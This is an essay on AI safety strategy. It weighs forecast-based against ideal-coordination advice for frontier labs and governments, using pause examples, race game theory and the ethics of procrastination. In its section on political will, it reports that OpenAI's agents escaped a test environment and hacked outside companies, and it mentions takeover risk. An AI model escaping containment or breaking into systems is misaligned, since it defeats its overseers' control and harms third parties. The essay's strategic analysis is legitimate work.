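# Should AI safety advice assume what labs and states will do, or what they ought to do?

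## Two ways to give advice about AI development

People who work on AI safety advise companies and governments on how to develop artificial intelligence without causing a catastrophe. Most of their advice concerns the frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, and the governments of the United States and China, which can regulate those labs, fund them, or bargain with each other over what they may build. The frontier labs include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese competitors are not far behind. No adviser can get all these labs and governments to listen at once, so anyone advising one of them has to assume something about how the others will act. The advice can reverse depending on whether the adviser assumes the others will do what they should or what the adviser predicts.

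Suppose a lab that cares about safety is about to train its next model, but its researchers cannot find a way to make the model safe. They may fear that it would help someone build a weapon or pursue goals nobody meant to give it. The second fear is about takeover risk, the estimated probability that AI systems with the wrong goals end up in control instead of people. Should the lab pause, meaning stop developing more capable models until it has a solution?

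The case for a lab to pause is strong if its rivals would pause too, because everyone gains time for safety research and no company loses customers for being careful. If the rivals would carry on, one of them will probably finish a comparable model some months later, perhaps with fewer precautions, and by then the lab that paused may have less money and less influence over the industry. The number of months depends on the lab's lead, meaning how far ahead in time one developer or country is of the next. A lab with a six-month lead could use part of it for safety work before anyone caught up. A lab in third place has no lead, so its pause would barely delay the arrival of dangerous models.

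In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that they expect the company would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They say one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would put a different company in front without starting the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warn that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. This is plausible, but a lone pause might do more than they allow. Governments and staff at other labs would see a leading company give up revenue because it thought its own work too dangerous, and some of them might respond. Judging whether they would again requires predicting what other people will do.

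Competition makes the question hard, and in 2026 it became pressing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many leading figures at American labs now think AI development may soon need to slow, but no single lab feels able to slow alone. Axios also reports that US labs and policymakers fear that stopping unilaterally would give China the lead. Amanda Askell and colleagues, quoted by the law and security site Lawfare, describe this as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Lawfare points out that labs need not be selfish to keep going, since each may sincerely believe that it is more careful than its competitors and that the world is better off if it continues. The labs also can't simply meet and settle the matter, because people inside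 them worry that working with competitors would draw the attention of antitrust regulators, an obstacle that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes.

### Forecast-based and ideal-coordination advice

Forecast-based advice is whatever recommendation does best given the adviser's predictions of what other actors will do. Ideal-coordination advice is what each actor should do, assuming the others also do their part. For the lab with the unsafe model, the ideal-coordination advice is to pause, along with everyone else at the frontier. The forecast-based advice might be to pause for as long as the lab's lead lasts, to continue and spend more on safeguards, or to pause because its rivals look likely to follow. Two advisers who agree on how dangerous the model is can therefore still disagree about what the lab should do.

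A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September comes close to pure ideal-coordination advice. The letter calls on all frontier labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which they would negotiate jointly and third parties could check. According to the letter, coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. The labs could follow this advice together, but a lab whose competitors refused to negotiate could not follow it alone.

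The distinction predates the current AI race. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, an early research agenda for the field, separated the study of "AI politics" from that of "ideal governance" and compared the two to different parts of planning a new city. The student of politics looks at what developers, residents and businesses each want, how they might harm one another, and how they could be brought to cooperate. The student of ideal governance draws up a master plan for the best city, starting from the question "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" Dafoe thought this question was of practical use because an answer could change the politics. Powerful actors may cooperate sooner if someone can show them a long-term arrangement that suits their interests.

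Real advice nearly always falls somewhere between the two. An adviser who predicted everyone's conduct, including that of the person asking for advice, would have nothing left to recommend. One who was sure that everyone would do their part would have no reason to recommend verification, which lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The ideal in the New York letter includes a small forecast, because the independent verification it calls for makes sense only if some lab might cheat.

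*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for frontier developers, has the same mixture. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work. They all resume only after someone has analysed the capability and put adequate precautions in place. The proposal assumes that labs will sometimes build something dangerous. But it treats companies' willingness to stop work because a competitor's model failed a test as open to change, while a pessimist would call it fixed.

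Labs can take a position between the two by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act, for example to pause, only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. This lets a company support the coordinated outcome without putting itself at a disadvantage by acting alone. Favaro and Clark's sentence about pausing is a little weaker, because "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, not a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains firmer promises of this form, and since February it has tied some of the company's commitments to what its competitors do. Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, dismissed the June offer as talk about an option that the company does not plan to take. Outsiders can't yet tell whether he is right, because the condition has not been met and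 a promise is easy to make while its condition looks remote.

### Three choices inside a recommendation

An adviser first chooses an addressee, the person, company or government that the advice is meant for and that can act on it. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, recommends that advisers start with the actors they might be able to influence, then work out what each could do, what it would be good for each to do, what incentives each has, and how to get each to act better. The options differ greatly between actors. A lab can open itself to an outside auditor, coordinate with other labs, or decline to build a risky system. A state can do things that no lab can, such as regulate a whole industry, take over a company or sign a treaty.

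The choice of whom to advise therefore largely determines whose behaviour to take as given. An American lab deciding whether to pause has to treat the conduct of Chinese labs as largely outside its control. The US government need not, because it can negotiate with the Chinese government. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 follows this logic. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not pledge that their own companies would stop. Competition constrains each company, and the government could ease that constraint for all of them.

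How much an adviser can treat as open to change depends heavily on political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies are ready to accept to reduce AI risk. Political will changes and is easy to misjudge. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training, and Lawfare cites this as an example of how little exhortation achieves against competitive pressure. Three years later senior people at those same labs were asking for the means to slow down, so an adviser who had assumed in 2023 that the labs' attitudes were permanent would have been wrong. The evidence on the labs' behaviour is more mixed. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least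 two outside companies. But signing a statement is a smaller step than pausing to deal with a break-in, which is itself a much smaller step than pausing until someone solves an open research problem.

Advice also depends on the period it covers. Over the next three months a lab can treat its rivals' training plans, the law and the supply of chips as settled, but over ten years all three can change. Verification is one example. Anthropic's essay says a pause would be hard to police because developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, the inputs have many other uses, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark think all of this is possible in principle, and they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the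 Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. But such regimes took decades to build, and they do not think the world has that long. Someone who expects AI systems to design their own successors within two years will therefore advise a lab as though strict verification did not exist, while someone who expects this in fifteen years may think that building it is the most useful thing to recommend.

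Some advisers deliberately assume a particular period. Holden Karnofsky's "nearcasting", as Stein-Perlman describes it, means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world otherwise much like today's. This limits speculation, but it also holds most of today's politics fixed, so the resulting advice will tend to be closer to the forecast-based kind. Stein-Perlman sees a case for giving such near-term worlds extra weight because they are easier to foresee, and because there will be time to revise the advice if events move more slowly.

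### Forecasts, recommendations and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. A recommendation is a claim about what someone ought to do. A plan sets out what several actors would do to reach a goal, usually in order. Stein-Perlman adds the idea of a playbook, which matches plans to different states of the world. A lab might have one plan for if its rivals pause and another for if they do not. He also proposes judging a plan by how much *trying* to carry it out improves important decisions, on average over the ways things might go. A plan can then be worth having even if the actors will probably never complete it, provided that the attempt leaves them better placed than they would otherwise have been. It can also fail this test if a half-finished attempt does harm, for instance if only the careful labs stop.

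One document can contain both recommendations and forecasts. AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) likewise describes it as a wish list, in contrast to the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a prediction. But *AI 2040* also contains forecasts, including that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive government action, and the group's judgement that its recommended course is plausible enough to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, as he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

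Readers have to test these parts in different ways. Evidence that the two governments distrust each other too much to make a deal counts against the claim that the plan is plausible, but it does not show that the deal would be bad or that they ought not to make it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned the plan's plausibility, saying that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and asked for at least a list of such assumptions. That is a fair request of any adviser, because people need to know which behaviour the advice assumes to tell when it no longer applies.

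Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If the staff of every frontier lab read, from people they trust, that no other lab will ever pause, each lab has one more reason to keep going. Such a forecast can be self-fulfilling, coming true partly because people believe it and act on it. An adviser who publicly tells one lab that its rivals will not stop is also telling those rivals that the lab will not stop.

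## How assumptions about others change the best choice

Each kind of advice follows a rule short enough to write in symbols. Let *a* stand for something the addressee could do, *b* for a combination of things that everyone else could do, and *U(a, b)* for how good the outcome would be if both happened. An adviser who gives ideal-coordination advice compares every pairing of *a* and *b*, finds the one with the highest *U*, and tells the addressee to do its part. An adviser who gives forecast-based advice picks the *a* for which this sum is highest:

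Σ P(*b* | *a*) × U(*a*, *b*), added up over every *b*

The term P(*b* | *a*) is the probability that the others do *b* if the addressee does *a*. For each option, the adviser lists what the others might do, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. The adviser then recommends the option with the highest total.

The forecast of what others will do should depend on what the addressee does, P(*b* | *a*), whenever others may react to it. A single forecast, P(*b*), is good enough for a small company that nobody watches, but rivals do watch a leading lab or a superpower, and may change what they do in response. As part of their case in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country that races towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could replace human thinking in most or all important tasks) makes its opponents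 more likely to race as well, so it can't treat their racing as fixed. The probability should reflect only the addressee's influence on others, not coincidence. For example, two labs might pause in the same week because both had seen the same alarming test result, without either causing the other to stop.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to each other in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their risk of losing everything if they won. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had chosen Unsafe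 in the round before, which was associated with nearly double the odds in one version of the analysis. The finding came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect. Although strangers in an online game are also very different from a company's board, the result counts against treating P(*b*) as good enough.

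### A pause with invented numbers

Take again the lab whose researchers can't make its next model safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe is 5% if all labs pause, 15% if none does, and 20% if only the careful lab pauses. The risk is highest in the last case because a less careful competitor would then build the dangerous model first. The adviser wants only to keep the risk down, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected risk.

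The ideal-coordination advice is to pause, because 5% is the lowest risk on the list. The forecast-based advice depends on *q*, the probability that the rivals follow if the careful lab pauses. Pausing leads to a 5% risk if they follow and a 20% risk if they don't, which averages 20 − 15*q* per cent. Carrying on leads to a 15% risk, assuming that the rivals never pause while the careful lab continues. Pausing is therefore better only if *q* exceeds 1/3. At *q* = 0.3 the lab should carry on (15% against 15.5%), and at *q* = 0.4 it should pause (14% against 15%).

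An adviser could easily misjudge *q* by relying on the rivals' record. The rivals in this example have never paused, but neither has the careful lab, so their record covers only what they do while it continues. Nobody has observed what they would do if it paused.

The threshold also depends heavily on the risk of pausing alone. If a lone pause raised the risk to only 16%, pausing would be better whenever *q* exceeded 1/11. If it lowered the risk to 14%, perhaps because it frightened a government into acting, the lab should pause even if it were certain that no competitor would follow. Two advisers who agree on what competitors will do can therefore still disagree about whether the lab should pause.

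The lab could also make a conditional commitment, offering to pause only if its rivals do. If the rivals accept with probability *r*, and the lab carries on when they refuse, the expected risk is 15 − 10*r* per cent.

| Option | Risk if *q* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.1 | Risk if *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 15% | 15% |
| Pause regardless | 18.5% | 11% |
| Offer to pause if the rivals do | 14% | 13% |

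Whenever *q* and *r* are equal and below 1, the offer beats an unconditional pause because it avoids the outcome in which the careful lab stops by itself. An unconditional pause is better only if rivals would follow an example considerably more readily than they would accept a proposal. At *q* = 0.6, for example, the offer is better once *r* exceeds 0.4. Rivals might respond more readily to a pause because a lab that has already given up revenue has shown that it is serious, while making an offer requires little sacrifice. But they may instead respond more readily to an offer, because refusing it keeps a strong competitor in the race, whereas a rival that ignores a pause no longer has to compete with the paused lab.

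In this example, making the offer can't do worse than carrying on, because a refusal leaves the risk at 15%. In practice, an offer could raise the risk, for instance if rivals used the negotiations to catch up.

### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied a version of this problem. An efficient economy meets certain conditions, for example that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit of it. *The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) showed that if some constraint rules out one of these conditions, the others are in general no longer desirable, even where a government could still meet them. Many economists had assumed that a government should meet as many of the conditions as it could.

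A standard illustration is a monopoly whose factory pollutes. The monopolist charges too much and so sells too little. Breaking up the monopoly will lower prices and raise output, but if the government cannot tax or limit the pollution, the extra pollution may do more harm than the lower prices do good. In the pause example, the best outcome requires both the careful lab and its rivals to stop. If none of them stops, the risk is 15%. If only the careful lab stops, the risk rises to 20%.

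Lipsey and Lancaster showed that "you should do it now" does not follow from "this would be best if everyone did it". Their result does not establish that the recipient of the advice should do the opposite, which depends on the particular case. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article first published in *Cato Journal*, argues that the theory is a feature of one kind of model, and that it suits blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues, which need plausible reasoning rather than proofs. This is a fair warning against deriving a policy directly from the theorem, and it also applies to the 5%, 15% and 20% above, which are only illustrative. But whatever the real figures are, anyone who tells a lab to pause solely because a universal pause would be best is relying on the inference that Lipsey and Lancaster refuted.

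Lipsey and Lancaster took their constraint as given and asked how best to act within it. A competitor's refusal to pause is different because it is a decision that the competitor can reverse and the addressee may be able to influence. Advisers who apply the theorem without noticing this difference treat the competitor's behaviour as independent of the addressee's choice, using P(*b*) instead of P(*b* | *a*).

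### Where the probabilities come from

An adviser who accepts the forecast-based rule still has to estimate the probabilities. One way is to derive them from incentives. Game theorists write down what each actor wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor could do better by changing only their own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's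 success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and with enmity *e* between teams, winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the change only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if that is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams, halving the enmity would reduce the chance to zero.

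Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when every team's capability is public, because the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead over the next team allows. With the same two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

These results are useful to people who could change the conditions of the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and directing research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. The results are less helpful to a team facing a particular rival, because the equilibrium choice is the best response only to a rival that also plays the equilibrium. Suppose one of the two hostile teams will keep its safety level at 0.9 because its founders insist on it. The model's payoffs imply that the other team then does best at about 0.75. Against a reckless rival at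 0.1, it does best at about 0.37. An adviser who assumed that either rival would play the equilibrium would recommend 0.5.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what happens if a player assigns subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, to an opponent's behaviour, as they would to anything else uncertain. They thought this clarified the distinction between how people ought to play and how they do play, which game theorists often lost in their search for "solution concepts" such as the Nash equilibrium. John Harsanyi, a leading game theorist, replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that they were ignoring the important information that players are rational and expect each other to be. He argued that even when players don't expect complete rationality, equilibrium reasoning can help them form reasonable expectations.

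Adversarial risk analysis keeps some of what Harsanyi wanted. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a framework for decisions against intelligent opponents, drawing on problems in counterterrorism and corporate competition. The analyst works for one side only. She writes down her uncertainty about what the opponent wants, believes and can do, and about how he reasons. For each of her options, she works out what each version of the opponent she has imagined would do, which gives her a probability for each of his moves. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) writes this as the probability of the adversary's action given the decision maker's, the same conditional probability as in the forecast-based rule. The analyst then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

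An adviser to the lab considering a pause might imagine two kinds of rival. One cares almost entirely about market share and would follow a pause with probability 5%. The other shares the careful lab's fears and would follow with probability 80%. If the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is the second kind, *q* is 0.275 and the lab should carry on rather than pause regardless of what the rival does. If the chance is 40%, *q* is 0.35 and the lab should pause. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a modest change in the adviser's opinion of a competitor can reverse the advice.

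Adversarial risk analysis also needs fewer judgements than its main alternative, a game-theoretic treatment of players with private information. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) notes that when *n* players move at the same time, adversarial risk analysis needs *n* − 1 probability distributions, while the game-theoretic treatment needs *n* × (*n* − 1). For five labs, that is four distributions instead of twenty.

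Equilibrium models go wrong when actors are not fully rational. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) objects that game theory treats opponents as "hyperlogical" and usually assumes that they share the same beliefs about one another and know that they do. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, also ask what an analyst should do when a game has several equilibria and the theory gives no single forecast. Real players can also depart far from a model, as the online race shows. In the equilibrium of a simplified version of the game, players start out Unsafe when the maximum risk from Unsafe choices is 60%, but start out Safe and then copy their opponent when it is 90%. Yet Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe at the two levels. Their model of how strategies spread fitted the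 data best when they allowed for a great deal of random behaviour.

Assigning probabilities directly to an opponent's moves can account for a stubborn or confused opponent, but the probabilities are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of that opponent. An American adviser may have very little evidence on how the leaders of a Chinese lab would respond to an American pause, and assigning a probability does not add any. Analysts also often estimate these probabilities by working out the opponent's best move, which assumes that the opponent is maximising something. This method will miss a lab that keeps training because nobody there has the authority to stop, unless the analyst thinks to include that possibility.

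With so little known, it seems better to give *q* a range and check whether the advice changes within it. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, it is unclear whether to recommend an unconditional pause. The conditional offer beats carrying on at any *r* above zero, so someone choosing between those two hardly needs a forecast.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. People who think slowing down is hopeless often describe the AI race this way. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one of them: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." The label is also common among researchers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, classifies capability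 races as prisoner's dilemmas, but it classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other will.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that one model of the race can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Two countries each develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If it is less than *c*, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the game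 is a stag hunt.

To see how this affects the advice, suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating alone then gains a country 2 points, before counting the danger. Suppose also that the adviser sees an 80% chance that the rival will go slowly, whatever the advised country does. The table shows one country's payoffs for three different costs. In the last row, each country that accelerates adds its own cost, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.

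| Cost of accelerating | Both go slowly | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate | Expected payoff from going slowly | Expected payoff from accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 3 (stag hunt) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 3 for each country that accelerates (a race nobody wins) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

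The forecast is the same in every row, but the forecast-based advice is to accelerate in the prisoner's dilemma and to go slowly in the other two games. Going slowly is better in the stag hunt only if the chance that the rival also goes slowly is above two thirds. It is better even if the rival is certain to accelerate in the race that nobody wins. The ideal-coordination advice is to go slowly in all three games, because that is always best for the two countries together.

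Even the prisoner's dilemma supports acceleration only if the rival's choice does not depend on the addressee's. Suppose the rival would go slowly with probability 80% if the addressee showed restraint, but only 10% if the addressee accelerated. With the same payoffs, going slowly then has an expected payoff of 5.4, compared with 5.2 for accelerating. A rival can respond this way because countries choose repeatedly. In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues let each country respond to any acceleration by accelerating in every later round. Restraint can then last, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and that mutual restraint gives higher payoffs before then than mutual acceleration. The threat is a weaker deterrent if AGI may be only a round or two away.

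*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing assume, then rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, which makes the race a stag hunt, or in their term a "trust dilemma". They illustrate it with a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if the chance that the other will do so exceeds one in nine, so even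 very imperfect verification could be enough.

Their payoffs are also illustrative, and low trust can still produce a race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. The United States therefore builds one if it judges the two outcomes equally bad.

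*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when a race between states changes from one kind of game to another. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses takes full precautions but may still win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about who would win, the formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if a catastrophe would be less than about 0.76 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 0.76 and about 2.2 times, the race is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 2.2 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If small differences in capability decide the race more reliably, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. Most people would call human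 extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, but government officials may not, particularly if they doubt that extinction is possible.

The advice can also differ between competitors in the same race. Suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning if both choose the same policy, uncertainty is still moderate, and a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader should then pause even if the other state races, while the state behind should race even if the leader pauses. The researchers call this world "Subversion".

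Firms can also keep racing to build AGI when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety, this happens once the market is larger than a critical size. A firm that drops out is still exposed to a disaster that another firm causes, so telling it, correctly, that the race is not worth winning might not change its behavior. The paper's remedies, such as merging firms or giving them ways to commit themselves, change the incentives, but they help only in some circumstances.

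Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the prize for coming first compares with the added danger. Nobody has measured either, so the label needs qualification. The comparison may also change as systems become more capable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US–China race as a series of games and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

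Most of these models also assume that both sides see the same dangers. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. If perceptions differ, *U* should reflect the addressee's view of the payoffs, and the forecast should reflect the rival's view of its own payoffs. An American official convinced that the race is a stag hunt should still expect China to accelerate if its leaders think the danger is small. With the payoffs in the second row of the table, the official should then recommend accelerating too, unless sharing evidence of the danger could raise the chance of Chinese restraint above two thirds.

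## May advice take people's expected failings as given?

An adviser who follows the forecast-based rule considers whatever other people will probably do, including things they ought not to do. If a rival is reckless, the adviser plans around the recklessness much as a farmer plans around the chance of drought. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this is legitimate, mostly by discussing a simpler case in which the person deciding is also the one who will fail to do what they ought.

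The standard example in this debate comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986), which adapted it from a case by Holly Goldman. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, the journal will ask someone less suitable. But if he accepts, he will keep putting off the review and never write it, which is the worst outcome because the book then gets no review. Only his own character stops him from writing it. The debate is about whether he should accept.

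Actualists answer no, because they think that what someone ought to do depends on what *would* happen if they did it, and if Procrastinate accepted, there would be no review. Possibilists answer yes, because they think it depends on what someone *could* do, and accepting is part of the best course of action open to Procrastinate. The two sides can agree on all the facts of the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they can even agree about what Procrastinate is able to do and still disagree about which of those things count as options when he asks what he ought to do.

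### What he would do and what he could do

The standard objection to possibilism is that it can recommend a first step that leads to disaster. In Goldman's version, a graduate student needs comments on a paper before presenting it to a possible employer. Procrastinate's comments would lead to a first-rate job offer and another reader's to a second-rate one, but if Procrastinate agrees to comment and then does nothing, the student will get no offer. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate ought to agree, and it would still imply this if the student's life depended on the comments. Christopher Woodard argues that this reasoning looks odd when only the person's own interests are at stake. Suppose a woman who is afraid of flying could buy a plane ticket and board, but would in fact buy the ticket and stay at home. It is hard to believe that the fact that she would stay at home has no bearing on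 whether she should buy the ticket.

Possibilists usually reply by separating two obligations. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review. He may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he will not write it. A possibilist can therefore agree that declining is better than accepting and doing nothing, while denying that Procrastinate's laziness has changed his unconditional obligation.

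Fred Feldman, a possibilist, applies a similar idea to advice. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him, when hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. Adults should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. Similarly, a friend may be right to tell Procrastinate to decline, even though Procrastinate ought to accept. This position is consistent but uncomfortable for advisers, because it implies that the most useful advice is sometimes false.

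Actualism has the opposite problem, since it excuses people from obligations because of their own vices. A conscientious colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it and do the work, but Procrastinate is excused because he is lazy. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a much worse case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though nothing compels him to kill anybody. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Most people would say that he ought to kill nobody on either day, which he can do.

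The actualists Jackson and Pargetter accept part of this complaint. They hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but they deny that this is a contradiction, because a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do either of them separately. Nor does he have to fail in one of these duties. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they explain that the reason for declining is that he would not write the review, so if he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that reason to decline.

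*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes another passage from their paper, in which the relevant duty depends on the question asked. If Procrastinate asks only whether to accept the review, the answer is no, but if he asks what to do about it from beginning to end, the answer is to accept and write it. Critics object that this doesn't tell him which answer takes priority.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Suppose Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games and give his spare money to charity tomorrow, but he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilism permits the games because he *could* still give the money afterwards. Andy's predictable weakness gives him a reason to read Singer, and possibilism leaves that reason out.

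Some philosophers hold views in between. Securitists take as given only what the person cannot now control. On this view, if Procrastinate would fail to write the review only because he would accept while already intending to break his promise, he ought to accept, since he can give up that intention now. But if no intention he could form today would get the review written next month, he ought to decline. Timmerman describes a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". A person's shortcomings don't affect what they morally ought to do, but they do affect what they practically ought to do, which may be to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later.

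Philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of these views. Securitism gives sensible answers in most everyday cases, and an adviser can apply it by finding out whether the failure is still within the person's control. But it can still recommend a terrible act to someone whose future self is vicious enough, so it only partly avoids the objection to actualism.

### Who is receiving the advice

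The disagreement matters less once the recipient of the advice is clear. Suppose the journal's editor asks a colleague whether to invite Procrastinate to write the review. The colleague should say no, because Procrastinate will never write it. The editor can't control his habits, so she can plan around them as she would around a slow postal service.

Procrastinate does control whether he writes the review. If he tells the editor that nobody can blame him for the missing review because he was never going to write it, she can reply that he should have written it. He may still use the forecast to plan, for example by declining or by asking a friend to hold him to a deadline. The asymmetry of address is that an adviser may take Procrastinate's delay into account when advising anyone, but he can't use it as an excuse himself.

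In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen (1991) found the same asymmetry in an argument about tax. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, Britain's chancellor, cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of the cut could argue that inequality is justified when it benefits the worst off, and that the rate should stay at 40% because talented people produce more at that rate, which benefits the worst off. Cohen examined how this argument changes with the person making it, and did not question whether talented people would produce less at 60%.

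A government economist can cite the drop in production as a fact about other people. The talented rich can't cite it in the same way, because they cause it by choosing to work less. Cohen says they would "in effect, go on strike" if they lost the extra income. If they believed that inequality is justified only if it helps the worst off, they could work just as hard at the higher tax rate, and the worst off would not need the inequality. The lower rate may still be sensible for a government that can't change their attitudes, but Cohen objects to calling the result just.

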